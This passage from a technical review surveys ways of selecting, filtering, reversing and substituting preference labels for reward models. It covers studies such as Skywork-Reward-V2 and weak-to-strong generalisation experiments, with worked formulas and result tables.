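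These results do not directly test asking people only where the model is unsure. *ActiveUltraFeedback* requests one comparison for every prompt, and its rules decide only which answers to compare. More importantly, none of these experiments against random selection had people answering live. The two studies with human labels support selecting queries for training reward models, provided the selection rule considers more than uncertainty. For fine-tuning a language model directly, the evidence favours comparing answers that differ greatly in quality, and random selection is a strong baseline.

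### Asking a stronger model instead

Developers can also send the uncertain pairs to a more capable AI. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to score responses continually. Reward models are fast, but style can mislead them. On a hard set of comparisons designed to test this, a leading reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, which is less than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, chose correctly 78.9% of the time, but it is far too slow to judge every pair.

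Xu and colleagues train a reward model that compares two responses directly and also estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a stronger judge decides. They leave out uncertainty from an even split in people's preferences, since a stronger judge can't remove it. For the same number of calls to the judge, this method gave more accurate preferences and a better final model than sending pairs at random.

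Their reason for comparing pairs directly also applies to other methods. Only the gap between rewards matters in a Bradley-Terry model, so one member of an ensemble might score two responses 2 and 0 while another scores them 12 and 10. Both predict the same preference, but their scores for each response differ by 10 points. A method that takes its bounds from separate reward scores, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does, could wrongly count that difference as uncertainty about which response is better.

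*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines query selection with label substitution. Each member of an ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are widely split, an outside labeller compares two of the responses. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label. In the experiments, the outside labeller was another reward model. On two small language models, *AERO* achieved higher win rates than three other methods given the same number of outside labels, though on one model its lead over the closest method was modest. Because *AERO* also trains on its own labels, these gains can't be attributed to query selection alone.

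### Practical failures

Choosing the pairs a model is least sure about may waste labels on pairs that nobody can settle. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, the number of labels needed to establish which response is better grows with 1/g², where g is the true gap between the two, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. They assume there are no exact ties, because no number of labels would resolve one. Prompts that make no sense cause a similar problem for rules that reward variety. Melo and colleagues warn that their own score could favour such prompts if the prompts are scattered widely enough. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a program that seeks out novelty gets stuck watching static.

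One remedy is to let people decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues let contractors say that two clips were impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data. *AERO* instead removes pairs before anyone sees them. It averages the entropy of the ensemble members' predictions and discards the pair if the average is above 0.6 nats, which for a single prediction means a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71. In the earlier table of two ensembles, this would drop the pair for which all three members predicted 0.5 and keep the one for which they predicted 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The filter avoids collecting labels for pairs that people can't usefully compare, but it also discards pairs on which the ensemble correctly predicts that people will disagree, so their disagreement never enters the data.

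Batches can be redundant because most scores estimate the value of a single label, as if the model would be retrained before the next question. When developers request hundreds of labels at once, near-copies of the same pair all score highly because none of them has a label yet. The smallest-margin rule can have this problem even without exact copies. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool with 60 easy pairs that varied in many ways and 40 hard pairs that mostly varied in the same way. The rule kept choosing hard pairs, so the model learned little about the rest. After up to 20,000 labels, the rule had settled far fewer pairs than any other method tested, including random selection.

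Finally, data chosen for one model may be less useful for the next, which will be unsure about different things. The limited evidence is fairly encouraging. Melikidze and colleagues tested their data on a reward model other than the one that had selected it, and the gains carried over. They didn't test a later generation of models whose responses and mistakes had changed.

Selected data is also not a fair sample of the original pool, so anyone who reuses it to train or evaluate another model may need to correct for how it was chosen. Zhao and Jun face a version of this problem within a single project. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't hold for questions chosen based on earlier answers, so the guaranteed version of their method ends by asking all the selected questions again.

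## Dropping or reversing labels the model disagrees with

Once people have labelled their pairs, developers can use a model to check the labels. This label filtering costs little because nobody has to review the pairs again. It also works on public datasets, whose original annotators the developers can't question.

Developers first train a reward model on the labelled pairs, or borrow an existing one. They score both responses in every pair and calculate the margin

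m = r(response the label favours) − r(other response)

A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the label. Developers can drop or reverse labels whose margins fall below a cut-off, or weaken them through label smoothing, which changes the loss on a pair to

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. With α at 0 this is the ordinary loss, and with α at 1 it reverses the label. In between, the label pulls p towards 1 − α instead of towards 1.

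Suppose a person prefers B in both pairs from the first worked example, where the model gave B a probability of 0.12 in one pair and 0.45 in the other. The table shows how strongly each label would affect the reward gap under five rules.

| Rule | Pair with a gap of 2 | Pair with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 0.88, narrowing | 0.55, narrowing |
| Smooth labels with p below 0.2, using α = 0.2 | 0.68, narrowing | 0.55, narrowing |
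| Drop labels with p below 0.2 | None | 0.55, narrowing |
| Reverse labels with p below 0.2 | 0.12, widening | 0.55, narrowing |
| Drop pairs with a gap below 1 | 0.88, narrowing | None |

The last rule drops examples where the model's probability is close to 50%, whatever the label. It therefore keeps the "B" label that the model gives a low probability and drops the one it gives just under 50%. Both kinds of rule are called confidence-based filtering, but results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

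### The case for filtering

Developers who filter labels argue that wrong labels damage training, and that a model fitted to many labels can be used to detect labels that don't fit the rest. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected. A user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the label marked the reply "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of sensible advice. Ten reward models, trained on the same data in different orders, gave this label an average margin of −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% that the label is right.

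The average margin was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had learned from the labels on those pairs. To check whether the labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and sorted them by margin into groups of 500. The original labels matched GPT-4's for 16% of pairs in the group with the lowest margins, 54% in the group closest to zero and 96% in the group with the highest.

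The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. After the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, those pairs were about as useful as normal ones. The tenth with the highest margins wasn't the best training set, because the model quickly overfitted to these easy pairs.

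Very negative margins clearly identified labels that GPT-4 would reject. But if GPT-4 and the reward models shared a bias, correct labels that conflicted with it would have looked like noise. With the lowest-margin labels reversed, the final language model beat an ordinary RLHF model on 66% of harmful prompts and lost on 10%, but on helpfulness it won 20% and lost 20%. Each result comes from 100 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

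One of their methods replaces every label with a soft one, equal to the sigmoid of the average margin. The person's choice then cancels out of the new loss, because swapping the label flips the sign of the margin and leaves the target probability for response A unchanged. The label still influences the ten models trained on it, but the final reward model is trained on their average margin instead of the label itself, so this is a form of label substitution.

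### Which errors a filter removes

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the damage from wrong labels by adding errors at known rates. The researchers treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted some of them, and used the results to train a smaller language model on summaries and dialogue. While fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The researchers put the usual error rate at 20–40%, so the value of filtering depends a good deal on where a dataset falls in that range.

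Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error. Random errors reversed every label with the same probability. Stochastic errors were more common when the two responses had similar rewards, as would happen if people found such pairs hard to judge. Gaussian errors came from adding noise to the rewards themselves, which also affects close pairs most. The filter kept a pair only if the reward model gave one response a high enough probability of being better. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs but improved results for stochastic and Gaussian errors at every error rate. It did not improve results for random errors, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data in all cases.

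The effect of dropping a pair depends on the kind of labeling error. The two worked pairs have score gaps of 0.2 and 2. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they will pick the lower-scoring response 45% of the time in the first pair and 12% of the time in the second, so dropping the first lowers the error rate among the remaining labels. If 20% of labels are instead wrong at random, both pairs are equally likely to be mislabeled, and dropping either leaves the error rate unchanged.

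However, this filter never compared the label with the reward model's output. A filter that did would have removed every random error, because the experiment counted a label as an error if it contradicted that same reward model. Real developers don't have a model that determines which labels are correct, so the gains from filtering the other two kinds of error are also a best case.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also filter by the size of the gap, and give a mathematical reason. Most datasets have one label per pair, and the usual loss treats that label as certain even if 40% of people would disagree with it. The resulting error is smaller when the probability that a person would agree with the label is close to 1 and similar across pairs. The alternative is to measure how people split on each pair, but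 if they split evenly, it would take about 97 labels to get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps, used those reward models to train three language models, and had GPT-4 compare the responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate was 80% with all the data and 90% with the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64% to 75% with half the data. Dropping 40% of the pairs at random also raised Mistral's win rate, to 69%, so part of its gain may be due to chance. They report the best result for each method, which also makes the gains look larger.

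The filtered reward models were hardly more accurate than the others on test pairs, but the accuracy predicted from their reward gaps was higher. The researchers count this as better calibration, though it is an improvement only to the extent that the models were underconfident before.

### Dropping compared with reversing

Reversing a label keeps the example in the training data, so it looks more efficient than dropping it. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this in *Clean First, Align Later* by comparing 13 cleaning methods. The most successful method dropped or reversed a label if most of a committee of six public reward models preferred the other response. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to Llama-3-8B's responses after DPO training on each version of the data.

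| Dataset | No filtering | Labels dropped | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (Bai and colleagues' data) | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Dropping labels worked better than leaving them unchanged on all four datasets, but reversing them worked worse on three. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee rejected and 50 that it kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, and reversing the label can't fix that. Some of the rejected labels were also correct, so reversing them introduced errors.

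The committee did better than GPT-4o alone. Using only GPT-4o lowered the score on HelpSteer2 to 5.66, even when the researchers just dropped labels. They suggest that a committee is more likely to reject pairs in which both responses are harmful, while a single judge has to pick a winner and so keeps about half of these pairs by chance.

Some of the results are hard to explain. A stricter rule acted only when all six models contradicted the label, so it dropped only some of the same pairs, yet it scored 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF, far below no filtering. The judge, a reward model, may also have had something in common with the committee. Liu and colleagues count it among the derivatives of an earlier Skywork model, and the committee's members came from the top of the leaderboard that this family dominated. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't tell how many good labels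 each method removed.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The most ambitious published attempt to solve this problem is Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight reward models released in July 2025. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models wrote most of the text, including a prompt or response in over 99% of the pairs.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, including all those that people had originally labelled. Language models noted each pair's type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked a subset. They had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they could consult language models. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide. A group of language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as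 examples in the prompt.

The developers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-checked pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs for labelling. They took up to eight if the reward model gave the human label a probability, p, of 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. For example, they retrieved four pairs for a label with a probability of 0.55 and one for a label with a probability of 0.88. This resembles query selection, with language models doing most of the labelling. The developers repeated the cycle eight times.

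In the second stage, the pipeline filtered the remaining public pairs, none of which had human labels, without human help. It applied the 0.5 cut-off described earlier, using the best reward model from the first stage. The group of language models then judged the labels that failed. A pair stayed only if its label agreed with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, and with either the first reward model or the language models.

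The two stages discarded about 14 million pairs. For an experimental version of their largest model, the developers reversed the labels on pairs from this pool and added them back. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The best earlier open model scored 73.8. Reversal worked here, although it had failed in most of Yeh and Li's tests.

The human-verified labels seem to explain the difference. In a first-cycle experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a longer comparison, the score after eight cycles was 72.2 without filtering. With human guidance, it was 79.0 when the developers only dropped labels and 83.0 when they also reversed some. Without human guidance, the scores were 74.2 and 74.5, so reversing labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing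 without it.

Asking more people wasn't enough on its own, however. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding the machine-written descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full checking procedure increased it to 3.2. The filter improved through careful human checking, some of which relied on other language models.

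### What 60% agreement means

Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge random samples of the labels that different filters had kept or reversed. The table's first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with the resulting labels. The last two are calculated for a filter that disagrees with a quarter of all labels, roughly the share in the conversations that Wang and colleagues studied. In those two columns, a label counts as wrong if the person checking it disagrees with it.

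| Filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with reversed labels | Wrong labels after dropping | Wrong labels after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% | 31% | 34% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% | 28% | 31% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% | 29% | 32% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% | 22% | 22% |
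| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% | 16% | 15% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% | 14% | 13% |

At 60% agreement, people would have left 40 of every 100 reversed labels alone. Reversing still cut the number of wrong labels from 60 to 40, but choosing labels at random would have left 50 wrong. Reversed labels at this level are also less reliable than the ones the filter kept, so adding them makes the dataset larger but less accurate. Reversing gives cleaner data than dropping only when people agree with the reversed labels more often than with the kept ones. The older models fell well short of this threshold, but the two new models together passed it.

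This would explain why reversal did so badly with a committee of public reward models. It also means a filter can be good enough for dropping labels but not for reversing them. When the filter is wrong, dropping loses some good data, while reversing turns that data into errors.

The 40 labels weren't necessarily all correct, because people don't fully agree on what is correct. In another test, annotators without tools matched the project's human-verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If people were evenly divided on a pair, about half would agree with either label. Some of the labels that a filter overturns may therefore reflect disagreement rather than mistakes.

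The 92% also calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues don't report the sample sizes, and they write elsewhere that their budget didn't allow a rigorous check of the reversed pairs. If the people who judged the samples followed the same guidelines as the annotators who labeled the filter's training data, the figure partly measures consistency with those guidelines.

### Whether hard pairs help

A low margin may also mean that the label is right but the pair is too hard for the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) favours this explanation. It found that models trained with DPO learn to classify pairs correctly in much the same order across different runs and training sets. Training on the pairs with the highest held-out loss made the model worse. The paper concludes that these pairs exceed the model's capacity and proposes Selective DPO, which leaves them out.

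The loss on a pair rises as the margin falls, so the pairs with the highest loss also have the lowest margins. The pairs that *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* calls too difficult are thus the kind that Wang and colleagues call incorrect. Either interpretation is a reason to drop them, but how long to leave them out depends on which is right. A wrong label is useless to every model, while a difficult pair with a correct label might teach a larger model something that a small one can't learn.

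Some evidence also favours keeping hard pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 improved by seeking out pairs similar to those its reward model got wrong. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, performance fell when they kept less than about half the data, which they attribute to the remaining pairs being too simple. In Yeh and Li's comparison, keeping only the most complex prompts gave a higher average score than using the unfiltered data on two of the four datasets and about the same score on a third.

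These findings are compatible if the value of training on a hard pair depends on whether anyone has checked its label. The Skywork developers had hard pairs relabelled, with human-verified examples as a guide, before training on them. Selective DPO has no such step, so leaving out the highest-loss pairs may well be safer. In these experiments, no one had people verify the labels of high-loss pairs and then trained models of different sizes on the correct labels, which would separate the two explanations.

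### When annotators disagree with each other

Developers can also filter without a model, by having several people label each pair and removing the pairs they disagree on. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-Reward* when building a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students labelled each pair against a written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

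A consensus filter and a model-based filter can make opposite decisions. If all three annotators prefer B and a reward model gives A a probability of 0.88, the consensus filter keeps the label and the model-based filter may drop it. If two annotators prefer A and one prefers B, a consensus filter that requires unanimity removes the pair, while the model-based filter keeps it because the same reward model also favors A.

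The consensus filter can't entrench a reward model's errors because it doesn't use one. But it needs several labels per pair, it misses mistakes that all the annotators make, and it removes most of the pairs people disagree about. If 60% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree only 28% of the time.

Jin and colleagues used this filter only for the test, where human consensus determined the correct answers. For part of the training data, GPT-4o wrote both the criteria and the labels, three other models checked that they were consistent, and agreement among the models determined what was included.

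A more recent method, from Huang, Zong and colleagues' *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), weights disputed pairs instead of discarding them all. It uses datasets with several human votes per pair. For each possible true answer (A, B or a tie), it estimates how often each annotator votes for A, for B or for a tie. It alternates between inferring the most probable answer for each pair from the votes and the annotators' estimated reliability, and updating the reliability estimates to fit those answers. It then drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie. These made up 29% of the pairs in one dataset, compared with 12% under simple vote counting.

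The remaining pairs receive a weight based on how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1), with s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the weighted vote in bits, ignoring votes for a tie, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. Suppose five equally reliable annotators vote and λ is 1. A unanimous vote gives s = 1 and a weight of 0.88. A vote of three to two gives s = 0.03 and a weight of 0.51, so the disputed pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

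With Llama-3-8B and DPO, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs on which annotators had said they were least confident raised it to 45.2%. Most of the gain came from inferring the answers, since the method without the weights still reached 45.4%. But with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

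The reliability estimates depend only on people's votes, so a reward model's blind spots can't affect them. But the method assumes that each pair has one true preference, and it infers that preference largely from what most annotators chose. An annotator who carefully and consistently disagrees with the majority will therefore get a low reliability score, as a careless one would. Huang and colleagues also found that many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

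## Replacing human labels with the model's own when it is confident

A label filter still needs someone to label every pair first. Self-training, the basic form of label substitution, needs human labels only for the first round. After that, the model retrains on its own confident predictions.

Researchers usually use self-training because labels are scarce. Another reason to use it, on tasks that people judge poorly, is that a model more capable than its supervisors will learn their mistakes if it trains on their labels. When the model confidently disagrees with its supervisors, that may be evidence that they are wrong. Researchers hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

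### Measuring weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

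PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 50%. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students trained on the weak labels in the ordinary way recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

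Part of the problem was that students copied their supervisors' errors. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The kind of error also mattered. In a simplified experiment, students barely improved on supervisors whose errors they could reproduce exactly. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

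### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues used the extra training term mentioned earlier, which rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

loss = (1 − a) × loss against the weak label + a × loss against the student's own hardened answer

A hardened answer is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1, and a sets how much it counts. Because the loss is cross-entropy, this is the same as training towards a single blended target:

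target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × hardened answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. The pull in the table is the difference between the student's probability and the target.

| Value of a | Target | Pull on the student's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.30 | 0.50, downwards |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15, downwards |
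| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.025, upwards |

The researchers set a to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learned mainly from the supervisor at first. In the example, the supervisor's label stops pulling the student down once a passes about 0.71.

The loss does not require the student to be confident. A student that gave "true" only 0.55 would normally get the same target of 0.825, and a much stronger upward pull of 0.275. The cut-off for rounding also changes with each batch so that exactly half the answers round to 1. If more than half the batch scored above 0.8, the answer in the example would round to 0 and its target would fall to 0.075. This suited the experiment, because "true" was correct for about half of each dataset, but the method therefore relies on knowing roughly how common each answer is. The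 method is also practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. On the preference data, the most successful method was instead to train the student beforehand on the text of the responses, without the preferences, which raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

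In another test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR was then about 5% with the confidence loss and close to zero without it.

Label filtering was less useful in these experiments. Keeping only the 5–20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70–80%.

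### Predicting which questions the model can answer

The confidence loss blends the two labels in the same proportion for every item. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead choose one of the two labels for each question, using a classifier that predicts whether the strong model can answer it correctly. To train the classifier, they had the strong model answer school science questions from the ARC dataset and checked its answers against the key.

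On a new task, the strong model trains on its own answer if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.8 of being right. Otherwise it trains on an adjusted version of the supervisor's label:

adjusted label = 0.9 × supervisor's label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels on similar questions

If the supervisor gives 0.3 and the average for similar questions is 0.9, the adjusted label is 0.36. The average includes questions that the strong model labelled itself, so its answers also slightly affect the labels for questions it leaves to the supervisor.

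Lang and colleagues tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The strong model had 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They compared the method with ordinary training, the confidence loss and four other loss functions. The table shows the PGR in per cent.

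| Task and supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Best alternative | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| SciQ, 1.8 billion | 44.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ, 1.8 billion | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| CosmosQA, 1.8 billion | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

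The selective method was the most accurate every time, but it led the best alternative by at most about 2.4 percentage points. Some of the improvement over ordinary training does not come from choosing labels. In one variant, the researchers trained the classifier together with the student but didn't use it to choose labels. With the larger supervisor, this alone raised the PGR from 45% to 64% on SciQ and from 18% to 33% on BoolQ. Extra training on ARC's correct answers may therefore explain much of the gain on those two tasks.

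The gate also has to work on tasks without an answer key. After training on ARC, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.48 on school maths problems, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who moved this gate from science to maths would therefore be choosing labels more or less at random. A classifier trained on maths problems reached 0.69. Lang and colleagues conclude that the classifier generalises to some degree across tasks and levels of difficulty, but the maths result is a clear exception.

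### Scoring the supervisor's labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard the supervisor's labels that are probably wrong instead of replacing them. This is label filtering, but the labels come from a small model instead of people. A trust function is a probe that scores each label using the supervisor's activations. It is like the probe described earlier for AI raters, but is a small neural network instead of a linear model. The researchers train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

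They report how much of the benefit of correct labels each method recovers, measured from the student's accuracy before training. This is stricter than PGR when the student starts out more accurate than its supervisor. On one set of knowledge tests, the supervisor scored 52.6% and the student scored 79.4% before training. Random weak labels raised the student to 86.0%, and correct labels raised it to 87.0%. The random labels recovered 87% of the benefit by this measure, but their PGR would be 97%.

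The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent. Within each row, every training set had the same number of examples.

| Test and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Highest trust scores | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
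| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The supervisors had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Across eight pairs of supervisor and student on the knowledge tests, trust scores did about as well as correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two. On chess, they did better in four, about as well in one and worse in three. In the knowledge and maths results, random weak labels came within about a point of the trust scores, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the filter. The other baselines included agreement between two supervisors and several public reward models. A 72-billion-parameter reward model specialised in maths beat the trust function in one of two comparisons.

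To find out why filtered weak labels could beat correct ones, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected and gave them all correct labels. This changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the largest student scored 43.6% instead of 44.1%. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from which puzzles it trained on. The trust function favours easy puzzles, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because training on random weak labels for equally easy puzzles gave a score of only 35.9%.

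They also repeated the process on chess, using each trained student as the next supervisor. The largest student then reached 48.2%.

A trust function needs correct labels for questions in the same format as the new task. The researchers used a general-knowledge test for the knowledge questions, easier maths problems for competition maths, and other chess puzzles for chess. The chess trust function had an AUROC of 0.84 with 1,000 labelled puzzles and 0.96 with 50,000. When one trained on chess was applied to knowledge questions, its AUROC fell to 0.56.

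In the knowledge and maths experiments, the researchers also used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep. They suggest that developers could instead set a cut-off using a small labelled sample from the new task. On chess, they used a sample of 3,000 puzzles to find a cut-off that kept 16% of the labels, with an error rate below the 10% limit they had set. However, after correcting for having tried thousands of cut-offs, they could not guarantee that any of them would meet that limit.

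Developers can't apply this method directly to human feedback, because the trust function takes a model's activations as input and people have none. They would have to use the activations of a model that reads the human's label, which is a different signal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

### Why a gate needs some correct labels

Both of these gates learned from questions with known answers, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a better design could avoid this. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. It constructs two cases with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students' predictions, but different true answers. In one case, the student improves on the first supervisor and does worse than the second, while in the other the reverse is true. The unlabelled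 data therefore cannot show which case is the real one.

Some correct labels would be enough to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and what is known about their training, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Their theorems don't cover a language model whose weights all change during training, but the difficulty isn't limited to linear students, since the same weak labels can be consistent with different sets of correct labels.

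In a related result, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that combining an initially biased strong model with biased weak labels does not, in general, lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested supervisors on a different kind. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones, covering 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. They compare the supervisor to a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine.

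RAVEN addresses this by using several weak supervisors and learning how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on items where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. Without the first stage, an untrained student could put most of the weight on whichever supervisor happened to match its own poor predictions. By the end of training, the most accurate supervisor usually had the highest weight, even though the method had no correct labels for the new data.

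Jeon and colleagues also tried this on preference data. In one test, they trained weak models on comparisons of helpfulness, then had them label comparisons of harmlessness. RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33% in preference alignment, and by more than 50% in image and text classification. But like any ensemble, it can't correct mistakes that all its members share, and its first stage would train the student on those mistakes.

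### From known answers to human values

The supervisors in these experiments were small models, and the researchers judged success against known answers, so none of the experiments shows that a confident model is right when it disagrees with people about values.

Burns and colleagues accept that small models make mistakes because they lack ability, and that those mistakes may look quite different from human ones. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, which would make copying easier than it was in their experiments. The test with the verdict in the prompt was an extreme case of easy copying, and most of the confidence loss's benefit disappeared there. They also point out that their strong models had probably seen similar questions during training, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. To partly address this,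 they tested image models whose initial training used no labels, and these still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. They suggest using real people to check the analogy, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models.

The reliance on known answers is harder to get around, because PGR can't be calculated without a ceiling. Four of the 22 language datasets concerned ethics, with questions such as whether an excuse is valid, but each question had one fixed answer. The results don't name the datasets, so readers can't tell whether the confidence loss helped on these four. The nearest equivalent in *Trust Functions* is a set of questions about social situations. On these questions, the trust functions had an AUROC of 0.76 with one supervisor and 0.69 with another, compared with almost 1 on the ARC science questions. The lower scores could mean that a model's activations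 reveal less about social judgment, or that the answer key is more debatable.

Preference data doesn't solve the problem, because its "correct" label is whatever a person chose. A student that overruled people for good reasons would be marked wrong. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues could use an engine to show that some moves marked wrong were stronger than the official answer. No comparable tool can settle whether a blunt refusal is better than a tactful one.

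The gate has the same problem. On questions of value, only people can mark the model's answers, so a classifier like Lang and colleagues' would learn when the model agrees with the people who did the marking. This could still save money, since a model that reliably predicts those people's choices can label routine pairs in their place. But that agreement would justify using the model only to predict their judgments, not to correct them.

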